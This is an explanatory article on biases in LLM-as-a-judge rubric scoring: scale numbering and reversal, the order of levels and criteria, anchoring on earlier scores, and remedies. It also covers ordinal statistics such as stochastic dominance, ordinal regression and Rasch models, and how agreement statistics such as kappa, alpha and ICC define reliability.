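Renumbering a scale can show whether a judge follows the number or the level. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models grade the coherence of news summaries on a five-point scale with four different numberings. The rank correlation with human scores should have been the same for all four, but it varied widely:

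| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

A smaller Qwen model favoured the number 2 both on the 0–4 scale, where it is the middle level, and on the 2–6 scale, where it is the worst. Some of the 2s on the second scale may instead come from outputs the software couldn't read, which Fujinuma recorded as the lowest score. All of these judges were small, and few developers would number a scale from 2 to 6, so the test is better evidence of the mechanism than of the errors in an ordinary evaluation.

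### Reversing the scale

The numbers also affect larger and newer judges. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, from November 2026, tested seven judges on five benchmarks by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, while keeping the criteria the same. The researchers then converted the reversed scores back by subtracting each from 6, so a 2 became a 4, or from 11 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. A judge that follows the meaning of the levels should give the same grade in both directions after this conversion.

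Some disagreement would occur without any reversal, because a judge doesn't always repeat its own scores, even at a temperature of 0. The researchers therefore ran the normal prompt twice and used the share of identical scores as a baseline. Their measure of the reversal's effect is

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run.

On the SummEval summaries, four of the judges had these results:

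| Judge | Two normal runs | Normal and reversed | Deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |

Reversing the scale affects Gemma 4 more than GPT-5.4, even though the two models' normal and reversed scores differ about equally. Gemma 4 gives almost the same scores when it grades again on the same scale, so the reversal accounts for nearly all of its disagreement. GPT-5.4 is less consistent even when the scale stays the same, and the reversal adds little.

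The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark combinations and zero in the other (GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, which consists of pairs with one verifiably correct answer). It was above 2 percentage points, the smallest effect the researchers treated as substantial, in 30 combinations, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 25 of those.

The judges at least partly followed the level descriptions when the scale was reversed. Agreement fell most for Gemma 4 on MT-Bench, from 95.6% to 62.3%. But a judge that wrote the same number in both directions on a ten-point scale would have had 0% agreement, because the conversion subtracts the reversed score from 11, and no whole number equals 11 minus itself. Gemma 4 therefore mostly followed the reversed meaning. The measure also treats a difference of one level the same as a swing from best to worst, so it doesn't show how far the other scores moved.

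In a further check on GPT-4o mini, two normal runs agreed 90.2% of the time and two reversed runs 86.6%, but a normal and a reversed run agreed only 65.0% of the time. The judge was fairly consistent within each direction, so confusion about the reversed scale doesn't fully explain the different grades.

Reversal affected some criteria more than others. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest deficit on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency, or whether the summary's facts match the article. The researchers suggest that a judge relies less on the numbers when it can check the response against something definite. That would be another reason to write levels around observable features, but the pattern has exceptions. On BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with a separate rubric for each task, safety was among the most affected qualities even though its criteria are fairly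 explicit.

### The order of levels and criteria

A rubric with described levels resembles a multiple-choice question, and models answering multiple-choice questions can favour an option because of where it appears. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models for this bias. They used ten versions of each five-level rubric. Five versions listed the levels in ascending order, each starting at a different level and wrapping around (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and the other five did the same in descending order. Each level therefore appeared twice in every position, so a judge that gave a response level 4 in all ten versions would choose each position 20% of the time.

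Most of the judges didn't do this, and they differed in which end they preferred:

| Judge | SummEval: first option | SummEval: last option | MT-Bench: first option | MT-Bench: last option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 23.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 19.3% | 20.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 18.9% | 26.2% |

The preference was weaker on MT-Bench, the closer of the two to ordinary assistant use. Its prompts, unlike SummEval's, included a reference answer, which may explain part of the difference. Five of the six judges showed the least position bias with three or five levels, rather than two or nine, so cutting a scale to two levels doesn't remove the problem. Changing the temperature didn't remove it either, nor did increasing reasoning effort in the two GPT-OSS models.

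The order in which the levels are listed can change which response ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt twice, once by their average score across ten orders and once by their average score across ten runs with the levels always listed from 1 to 5. The two rankings had different top responses on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. For a developer who shows users only the best of several responses, that is a large effect from an arbitrary choice of layout.

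Some of these changes may have causes other than a bias toward one end of the list. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no such bias on average, but its top response still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties may explain some of these changes. Ten runs with the same order at a temperature of 0 give nearly the same whole number each time, so responses often tie, while averaging over different orders gives fractions that separate them. The new top response may therefore be one that had already tied for first place.

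The order of the criteria also matters when one prompt asks for several scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the order of the six criteria in the story dataset HANNA and the four in SummEval, without changing any criterion's scale. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest single gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. On HANNA, the same model scored engagement 0.52 points above its average when it came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

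This is an easily missed drawback of grading instruction following, usefulness, detail and relevance in a single call. If relevance always comes last and gets the lowest average score, its position in the prompt may be the reason. A developer who compares two versions of an assistant should at least keep the criteria in the same order for both, or grade each criterion in a separate call.

### Labels, reference answers and earlier scores

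Renaming the levels also changes scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) started with a prompt that listed levels 1 to 5 in ascending order, without a reference answer. They changed one feature at a time and counted how many scores differed from the originals. Five judges graded responses from four benchmarks at temperature 0, but the test with reference answers covered only two benchmarks, BiGGen Bench and FLASK.

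| Change to the prompt | Smallest share of scores changed | Largest share of scores changed |
|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 down to 1 | 20% (GPT-4o) | 46% (Qwen3-8B) |
| Letters A to E instead of numbers | 18% (DeepSeek-V3) | 37% (Qwen3-8B) |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 16% (GPT-4o) | 52% (Qwen3-32B) |
| Reference answer added, with a score of 5 | 35% (Mistral Small) | 49% (Mistral Small) |

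These shares overstate the effect of the changes, because some scores would have changed anyway and the experiment had no repeat run to measure how many. Most of the score changes were also small. When letters replaced numbers on BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o changed 18% of its scores, by an average of 1.2 levels.

On the two benchmarks with human scores, switching to letters changed each judge's rank correlation with those scores by less than 0.03, sometimes up and sometimes down. The differences are too small and inconsistent to support a general rule in favor of unconventional formats such as letters or a descending order, which Li and colleagues recommend because these formats sometimes improved accuracy. A developer could still test a few formats on a graded sample.

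Unlike a label, a reference answer gives the judge real information, so some scores ought to change. But the score attached to the reference may also pull other scores towards it. Li and colleagues first noticed something like this while evaluating a financial advice assistant, when adding one example of a 4-point response shifted the scores of unrelated responses. To study this, they had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write reference answers for levels 1 to 4, with one model writing and the other checking that the answer matched its level. When the prompt included one of these weaker answers, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give scores close to the reference's. With a 5-point reference, this pull largely disappeared, and agreement with people was at or near its highest.

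The references differed in both text and score, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the score from that of a mediocre example. Attaching different scores to the same text would separate them. The advice to use a full-mark answer still seems sound, and it fits Lin's finding that judges grading exam questions benefited more from the official answer than from level descriptions.

A judge may also see an earlier score for the response it is grading. This can happen when an assistant revises its work until a judge accepts it and the software leaves the last grade in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score affects the new one. They used 20 fixed texts, eight judges and a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one of three conditions, the prompt described the text as a revision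 and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which was a random number below 4 unrelated to the text's quality. The experiment made 100 calls for each combination of text, judge, condition and one of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
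| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The fall in the average score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. It was 0.05 points on average for code reviews and around 0.3 points for creative writing, factual answers and summaries.

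When GPT-4.1 graded one piece of creative writing without seeing a previous score, it gave a 5 a probability of 92.6% and a 4 a probability of 7.4%. When the prompt included a previous score, the probability of a 4 rose to almost 100%. A previous score of 1.0 had nearly the same effect as one of 3.9, which suggests that GPT-4.1 was responding more to being told that the text had failed before than to the number itself. Lowering the grade for that reason isn't obviously irrational, since the prompt presented the score as a genuine evaluation. But it would be a mistake for a system to count the second grade as an independent opinion.

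Warning the judge to ignore earlier scores did not reliably help. On one summary, the extra information lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 with the warning, and by 0.63 when the judge had to reason step by step. The same warning did better when the task was to sort 219 business messages into categories. Showing a wrong earlier label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 points without the warning and not at all with it. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that the direct solution is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

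### Remedies and what they gain

A scale must have a direction and its levels must appear in some order, but a developer can vary both and average the results. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tested averaging one normal run with one reversed run. Compared with a single normal run, averaging raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases and accuracy at picking the better response in 17 of 21. The gains were modest. Gemma 4's rank correlation with people on SummEval rose from 0.394 to 0.408, and its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 82.8% to 85.9%.

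However, two runs have an advantage over one whichever direction they use, because averaging them reduces some random error and allows half points, which break ties. For a fairer test, the researchers compared the mixed pair with two normal runs and with two reversed runs, using four open models on the five benchmarks. The mixed pair was not clearly better than both in any of the 20 cases. For Gemma 4 on RewardBench, it beat two normal runs by 2.8 points but two reversed runs by only 0.2, so the reversed scale may have worked better for that judge. Averaging both directions would cancel the bias completely only if the two directions produced equal and opposite errors, which is not guaranteed.

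The evidence for shuffling the levels is somewhat better. Xu and colleagues compared the average of their ten balanced orders with the average of ten runs in the usual order. The balanced orders had a significantly higher correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 cases, by 0.018 to 0.083, and were never significantly worse. Ten random orders did about as well, so exact balance didn't matter much. A developer also doesn't need all ten orders. Averaging three gave 70% of the improvement that ten balanced orders gave over a single run, and averaging five gave 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

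Part of this improvement probably comes from averaging rather than from removing position bias. The repeated runs used a temperature of 0 and were almost identical, so averaging them achieved very little, whereas different orders produce different scores to average. The comparison can't fully separate the two effects. Three to five shuffled orders are a reasonable choice when a developer can afford the extra calls, but a single shuffled order is not, because it lowered the rank correlation with the reference scores in 15 of 20 cases in the tests by Li and colleagues.

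Shuffling the criteria produced a similar but weaker result. Balanced orders beat a fixed order in 6 of 12 cases, and correlation increased by 0.006 to 0.090 across all twelve.

Changes to the wording take less compute because they need only one call. Xu and colleagues estimated how strongly position affected the choice of level under several prompts. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced the effect by 1%, and asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%. Adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced it the most, by 34%. Writing the levels as continuous prose instead of a list made the effect 21% stronger.

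Developers with access to the score distribution can correct it directly. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, first ask the judge for a random number on the rubric's scale. On a five-point scale, an unbiased judge would give each score a probability of 20%. If the judge instead gives a 3 a probability of 40%, the method at full strength multiplies the probability of a 3 in every later grade by 0.2/0.4, or one half. It adjusts the other scores in the same way and rescales the results to add up to 1. The researchers choose the strength of the correction using human-graded examples.

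In tests with five small models, the version that includes the grading task in the request for a random number raised the average rank correlation for summaries from 0.344 to 0.380. For the helpfulness of assistant responses in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, it raised the correlation only from 0.130 to 0.138, while an older correction method reached 0.156. These judges agreed so poorly with people about helpfulness that their bias toward certain numbers can't have been the main problem.

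Fujinuma makes the correction with a smaller model from the same family. Related models tend to favour the same numbers, so subtracting a share of the small model's log-probabilities from the large model's removes some of this shared bias. For Qwen2.5 14B, this raised the rank correlation on the 2–6 scale from 0.313 to 0.426. It made almost no difference on the usual 1–5 scale, where the correlation rose from 0.468 to 0.470.

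A remedy can remove a bias completely without improving the judge's agreement with people. Suppose people give three responses a 2, a 3 and a 4, and a judge that prefers later options gives them a 3, a 4 and a 5. Removing the extra point corrects every score, but agreement measured by correlation doesn't rise because it was already perfect. A bias can also increase agreement by accident. If people give most responses a 4, a judge that favours 4 will often match them, and correcting the preference may reduce the number of matches. Agreement is also limited by the judge's other mistakes, which remain after the correction, and by errors in the human ratings.

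Correlation with human scores is a poor guide to whether shuffling the levels is worthwhile. When Xu and colleagues varied the order of the levels, GPT-OSS-120B's correlation rose by only about 0.02, but the top-ranked summary changed for 38% of the articles. A developer who only wants to know how an assistant performs on average can probably ignore these changes, but they matter to a developer who uses the judge to select answers or training data.

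## Whether levels can be treated as numbers

Averaging several runs, or reporting an assistant's mean score over a thousand prompts, treats levels as numbers. The argument against doing this has four steps:

1. The levels of an ordinal rubric have no fixed spacing, so any numbering that keeps their order represents them equally well.
2. A mean depends on the spacing. Coding four levels as 1 to 4 makes the step out of the worst level worth exactly as much as the step into the best one.
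3. For some sets of grades, two numberings that both keep the order disagree about which mean is higher.
4. In those cases, the winner depends on the numbering someone chose as well as on the grades.

Three responses from each of two models are enough to show the disagreement:

| Model | Levels earned | Mean, coded 1, 2, 3, 4 | Mean, coded 0, 50, 80, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 1 | 3.00 | 66.7 |
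| B | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 | 70.0 |

Under the second coding, the largest improvement is from level 1 to level 2, which is reasonable if a level 1 answer is useless. A defender of averages can still object to step 1, because developers usually know something about the spacing even if they don't know it exactly. Hardly anyone, for example, would code four levels of usefulness as 0, 1, 2 and 1,000.

### Comparisons that survive every recoding

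Some comparisons come out the same whatever the spacing. To find them, it helps to write the mean in terms of the steps. If level k has the value vₖ, then

mean = v₁ + Σ (vₖ − vₖ₋₁) × (share of responses at level k or above),

where the sum runs from level 2 to the top. Two-thirds of A's responses reach level 2, two-thirds reach level 3 and two-thirds reach level 4. For B, the shares are all, two-thirds and none. A's lead is therefore two-thirds of the top step minus one-third of the bottom step, and A wins unless the bottom step is more than twice as large as the top one. In the second coding those steps are 50 and 20, so B wins.

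If one model's share of responses at or above each level is at least as large as the other's, and larger for at least one level, it has the higher mean under every numbering that keeps the levels in order. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. If each model has the larger share for some level, as here, either can have the higher mean, depending on the numbering.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, argue that researchers should check for dominance before they compare means or medians. In one of their invented examples, 100 Marines and 100 students report how often they feel sad. When the answers are coded from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75. But 30% of the Marines answer "always", compared with 20% of the students, so it would be misleading to say simply that students are sadder.

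Recoding the levels also preserves the order of medians, at least with an odd number of grades, and doesn't change the chance that a random response from one model beats a random response from the other. Both measures favour A, which has a median of 4 against B's 3 and wins six of the nine possible pairings. The share of responses at the bottom level doesn't change under recoding either, but it favours B. Whether two excellent answers make up for a useless one depends on what users need, so the developer can't settle it with a statistic.

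### How often the problem matters

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, reviewed the articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", a common type of rating scale. Every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model, which treats the scores as ordinary measurements. Liddell and Kruschke showed that such analyses can detect differences that don't exist, miss real ones and reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several ordinal ratings, such as a response's scores on four criteria, doesn't solve these problems.

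Even when the steps between levels are equal, the model with the higher mean quality can get the lower average grade. Suppose each response has a hidden quality, and the boundaries between levels 1 to 4 lie at 0, 1 and 2. Model C's responses have a mean quality of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 2, and model D's have a mean of 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both follow a normal distribution, C's average grade is 3.03 and D's is 3.29. C produces more outstanding answers, but they can't receive a grade above 4.

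The average grade may be the right guide here, since D is more consistent and a user may gain little from quality beyond "highly useful". Kruschke's blog post *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018) gives a real case in which a t test on star ratings ranks one film higher and an ordinal model ranks the other higher. A reader objected that one film had about ten times as many ratings as the other and that the ordinal model's ranking seemed wrong. Kruschke replied that the model accounts for the number of ratings, but agreed that the hidden mean isn't the only guide to a film's quality. The reviewers were also self-selected, which made the results hard to interpret.

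The usual reply to this argument is that means are good enough in practice. Jones (2021) cites a 1983 paper by Johnson and Creech for the view that ordinary regression loses little when a scale has five or more levels, but warns that later work found serious errors. The reply is weaker for DeepSeek's criteria, which have only four levels. Both sides can be right, because the reply concerns typical cases and Liddell and Kruschke were showing what can go wrong.

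It makes sense for a developer to report the share of responses at each level and recompute the means with two or three plausible numberings. If the same model leads each time, the choice of numbering hardly matters. If the lead changes, the developer has to decide how bad the bottom level is. Weighted kappa and the mean of a score distribution also depend on the spacing between levels.

### DeepSeek's bands

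DeepSeek-GRM's bands of 1–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–10 points have midpoints of 1.5, 4, 7 and 9.5, so the steps between them are nearly equal. With these values, A averages 6.83 and B 6.00.

The judge doesn't have to use midpoints, though. If it gives A the lowest points in each band (9, 9 and 1) and B the highest (8, 8 and 5), A averages 6.33 and B 7.00. Every response is still on the same level, so the lead has changed only because of differences within bands. A rise from 6 to 8 also adds more points than a rise from 8 to 9, even though only the second changes the level. A developer who averages these points should check whether the result holds when every score in a band has the same value.

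### Weights and minimum requirements

A weighted sum of criteria also assumes that points gained on one criterion can make up for points lost on another at a fixed rate. If instruction following has twice the weight of detail, two extra points for detail make up for one point lost on instruction following, wherever those points fall on the two scales.

Sometimes that is fair. A user asks for five museums with their opening hours, and the assistant lists four but adds ticket prices and a warning about Monday closures. Many users would accept that trade. But if the user needs a summary in French and gets one in English, extra detail doesn't help. With invented scores, a plain average can still favour the English one:

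| Summary | Instruction following | Usefulness | Detail | Relevance | Average | Average with instruction following doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, in English | 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 7.50 | 6.60 |
| Adequate, in French | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7.25 | 7.60 |

Doubling the weight corrects the order, but it also doubles the penalty for a trivial lapse such as one sentence too many. A gate, or minimum requirement on one criterion, addresses only the serious failure. For example, the developer could count a response's other scores only if it reaches the second-highest level for instruction following. Among responses that pass, a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another. The gate uses only the order of the levels, so changing the numbers assigned to them doesn't affect which responses pass.

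A minimum requirement has to apply to the final score, not just to the score for one quality. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used ten judges, each of which scored one quality from 0 to 4. Its truthfulness rubric caps the score at 0.9 if a core claim is demonstrably false. But under a plain average, a response with 0.9 for truthfulness and 4 from the other nine judges would still score 3.69, so the cap would have almost no effect on the final score.

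The same experiment tested whether a program could learn a better way to combine the ten scores. It used 2,000 responses from UltraFeedback. In place of human ratings, a language model played 14 characters, such as a professor, a parent and a child, and rated responses from 0 to 10. Each response's target score came from one character chosen at random. The results show the share of variation in the target scores (R²) that each method explained:

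| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Learned linear rescaling | 0.544 |
| Generalised additive model | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

The additive model fits a separate curve to each judge's scores and adds the results. It can give a rise from 1 to 2 more weight than a rise from 3 to 4, but a high score from one judge can still offset a low one from another. The neural network can learn exceptions to this offsetting, such as a low truthfulness score that cancels the rest, but it did only 0.003 better.

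More than half of the gain over the plain mean seems to come from simple rescaling, which can't change the order of the responses. The learned combinations still held up much better under distortions that preserved the order of the judges' scores, which reduced the plain mean's R² by up to 40%. But because the targets came from simulated people, the experiment can't show which exchange rates real users would accept.

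### Ordinal regression

A developer can also estimate the spacing from the grades. Ordinal regression assumes that each grade comes from a continuous hidden quality that thresholds cut into levels. In the version that Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) recommend for most rating scales,

probability of level k = F(τₖ − η) − F(τₖ₋₁ − η),

where η is the average hidden quality of the model being graded, τₖ is the threshold between levels k and k + 1, and F is a cumulative distribution function, usually the normal one. For the bottom level the second term is 0, and for the top level the first term is 1.

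Suppose the thresholds are −1, 1 and 2, so that level 2 covers twice as much of the hidden scale as level 3. Two models whose average quality differs by one unit would then receive these grades:

| Average quality | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 68% | 14% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 48% | 34% | 16% |

The software finds the thresholds and qualities that make the observed grades most likely. The steps between levels no longer have to be equal, but the result depends on the assumed shape of the hidden distribution. A developer should also let the spread differ between models, as it did for C and D.

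Researchers have adapted the method to LLM judges. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) links a judge's hidden score to the human hidden score through a multiplier and an adjustment for measured features, and uses the judge's ratings to predict human ratings. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each version of the judge's prompt its own thresholds and a discrimination value, which measures how sharply that version separates good responses from bad ones.

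### The many-facet Rasch model

When several judges share the grading, a model's average also depends on which judges it got. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, includes a term for this. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose it for scores given to assistants. In its usual form,

log(probability of level k / probability of level k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

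Here θ is the ability of the model being graded, δ is the difficulty of the prompt, α is the severity of the judge, and τₖ is the threshold for the step from level k − 1 to level k. All four are measured on the same scale, in logits.

Take a model with θ = 1, a prompt with δ = 0.5, and thresholds of −1, 0 and 1. For a judge with a severity of 0, the right-hand side is 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 for the three steps. Adding these up from the bottom gives 0, 1.5, 2 and 1.5 for the four levels. The exponentials are 1, 4.48, 7.39 and 4.48, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities. A stricter judge, with a severity of 1, gives noticeably lower grades:

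| Judge's severity | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 26% | 43% | 26% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 26% | 43% | 26% | 6% | 2.1 |

A weaker model, with θ = 0.5, would average 2.5 with the lenient judge. If each judge graded only one of the models, the weaker model could therefore get the higher average.

The Rasch model doesn't remove the dispute over A and B, however. If the same judges grade A and B on the same prompts, it ranks them by their total scores with the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4. A has 9 points and B has 8, so A ranks higher, and the thresholds affect only how far apart they are. This follows from the assumption that higher ability raises the log-odds of every step by the same amount. The Rasch model's main benefit is therefore its correction for judges and prompts, which is most useful when different models face different judges or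 prompts.

### Severity in LLM judges

LLM judges can differ greatly in severity. In the study of Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli found a gap of 219 points between the most lenient and the strictest of 12 judges, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A constant difference in severity doesn't affect correlation, and the judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

Severity also changed in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company, by up to 133 points. A developer who replaces the judge between two evaluations could mistake such a shift for a change in the assistant. Regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. Sunkavalli recommends using 30 to 100 human-graded essays to correct a judge's severity against human standards, which removed most of the error that calibration can remove.

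The Rasch model can also show whether the levels work as intended. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models grade social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the estimated thresholds were out of order. If the threshold for level 4 is lower than the one for level 3, level 3 is never the most likely grade, however hateful the comment. The nine models still agreed well with one another on the violence question (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), so agreement alone would not have revealed the problem. The usual fix is to merge neighbouring levels.

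Estimates of quality can be wrong even after a correction for judges' severity. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to the scores that 17 small open models gave 1,600 news summaries and another to human scores for the same summaries. The language models' estimates of quality were more precise than the human ones (reliability of 0.948 against 0.859), but the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the seven largest judges and the three human experts. Errors that judges share become part of the estimated quality, so adding more judges with the same errors makes the estimate more precise without making it more accurate.

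Katoch and colleagues combined scores and pairwise verdicts from MT-Bench in one statistical model, with terms for position, length and a judge's bias toward models from its own family. The corrected and uncorrected rankings disagreed on about one pair of models in ten. It is hard to tell which ranking is better, because the correction raised models from the judge's own family, although removing a bonus should lower them, and the 95% interval for position bias includes zero. The published results also don't include severity estimates.

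### Data and assumptions

The judges' assignments must overlap, directly or through a chain of other judges. If one judge grades only model A and another grades only model B, no analysis can distinguish a strict judge from a weak model. Each level also needs enough grades to estimate its thresholds, which is a problem for a ten-point scale if the judge rarely gives a grade below 6. The scores show only how severe the judges are relative to one another. Comparing them with a human standard requires some human grades, and people also differ in severity. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a Rasch model to correct for these differences.

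Judges don't have to agree with one another, but each has to apply the criteria consistently, as *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out. The basic model gives each judge a single severity for everything it grades, but Sachdeva and Boudol found that severity varied with the group a comment targeted. The difference was significant in 82 of 126 combinations of judge and group. Reversing the question order also made four of the nine judges significantly stricter. Extra terms in the model can capture such differences, but each one needs more data.

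The model also assumes that a single quality underlies the grades and that the errors remaining after it accounts for ability, difficulty and severity are independent. Judges from the same family may well violate the second assumption. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which statisticians developed these methods. A developer who uses one fixed judge and the same prompts for every assistant can compare the assistants without a Rasch model, since any constant severity affects them all alike.

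## How reliability is defined and measured

A judge that always scores one level below people can rank assistants perfectly and still never give the same grade as a person. Whether to call it reliable depends on which of four questions a developer is asking:

- Repeatability: does the judge give a response the same score when it grades it again?
- Agreement between judges: do different judge models give the same score?
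- Agreement with people: do the judge's scores match human scores?
- Validity: do the scores measure the quality that the criterion names?

A judge that does well on one measure of reliability won't necessarily do well on another. A judge that gives every response a 3 is perfectly consistent with itself but doesn't separate good responses from bad ones. Two judges that both reward length will agree with each other, and with any people who like long answers, even if they are supposed to be grading relevance.

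Repeatability is the easiest to check because it needs no human grades. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges' scores on several text-generation tasks varied a great deal between runs and were, in the worst case, "almost arbitrary". Newer models can be steadier. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items, although OpenAI fixes its temperature at 1. Perplexity's Decider, which returns probabilities for the permitted levels and writes no text, repeated every verdict on a second run minutes later.

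Random variation in a judge's scores also limits how well they can agree with those of other graders. If the scores from two runs correlate at 0.64, the expected correlation between one run and human scores is at most 0.8, the square root of 0.64.

### What each agreement statistic forgives

Suppose people give six responses the levels 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 on a four-level scale. A strict judge gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, always one level too low. An erratic judge gives 2, 4, 3, 3, 4 and 2, so it matches people on four responses and misses the other two by two levels. The common statistics rate these judges very differently:

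| Statistic | Strict judge | Erratic judge | What it forgives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 67% | Matches that are due to chance |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.29 | 0.50 | The size of a miss |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.57 | 0.00 | Small misses, in part |
| Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | 0.53 | 0.08 | Small misses, in part, and missing scores |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | 0.62 | 0.00 | Small misses, in part |
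| Intraclass correlation (consistency) | 1.00 | 0.00 | A constant difference in severity |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.00 | Any difference that keeps the order |

Exact agreement is the share of responses that get the same score from both graders. It can be high even when a grader has no skill, if most responses belong at one level. On the HelpSteer2 responses in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a constant prediction matched 60.0% of the human labels, while the graders Gemini 3.8 Flash and Luna matched 54.6% and 39.2%.

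Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the chance agreement. To get Pₑ, one multiplies the shares of responses that the two graders put at each level, then adds up the products. People and the strict judge each put a third of the responses at level 2 and a third at level 3, and they share no other level. Pₑ is therefore 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9, and kappa is (0 − 2/9)/(7/9) = −0.29. By this measure the strict judge is worse than chance, because kappa treats a miss by one level as a complete miss.

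Quadratic weighted kappa counts each miss by its squared distance:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

The strict judge's scores all differ from the human scores by 1, so the average squared gap is 1. Pairing each human score with each of the judge's scores gives a chance average of 7/3. Dividing the observed average by the chance average and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. For the erratic judge, the observed and chance averages are both 4/3, so the same calculation gives 0.

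Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement. It works with any number of graders, tolerates missing scores and lets the researcher choose how to measure the distance between scores. The ordinal version uses the ranks of the levels instead of their numerical values. Alpha calculates expected disagreement from all the graders' pooled scores, which is why the strict judge does slightly worse on it than on weighted kappa.

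The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses. It has two common versions. The absolute-agreement version counts a difference in severity as error, and Li and colleagues used it to compare scales of different lengths. The consistency version ignores that difference. A paper that reports "the ICC" without naming the version omits important information, because the strict judge could get 0.62 for absolute agreement or 1 for consistency.

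Correlation is the easiest statistic for a judge to do well on. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of 0.45. The paper tested 54 models that graded answers as wrong, partly right or right. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

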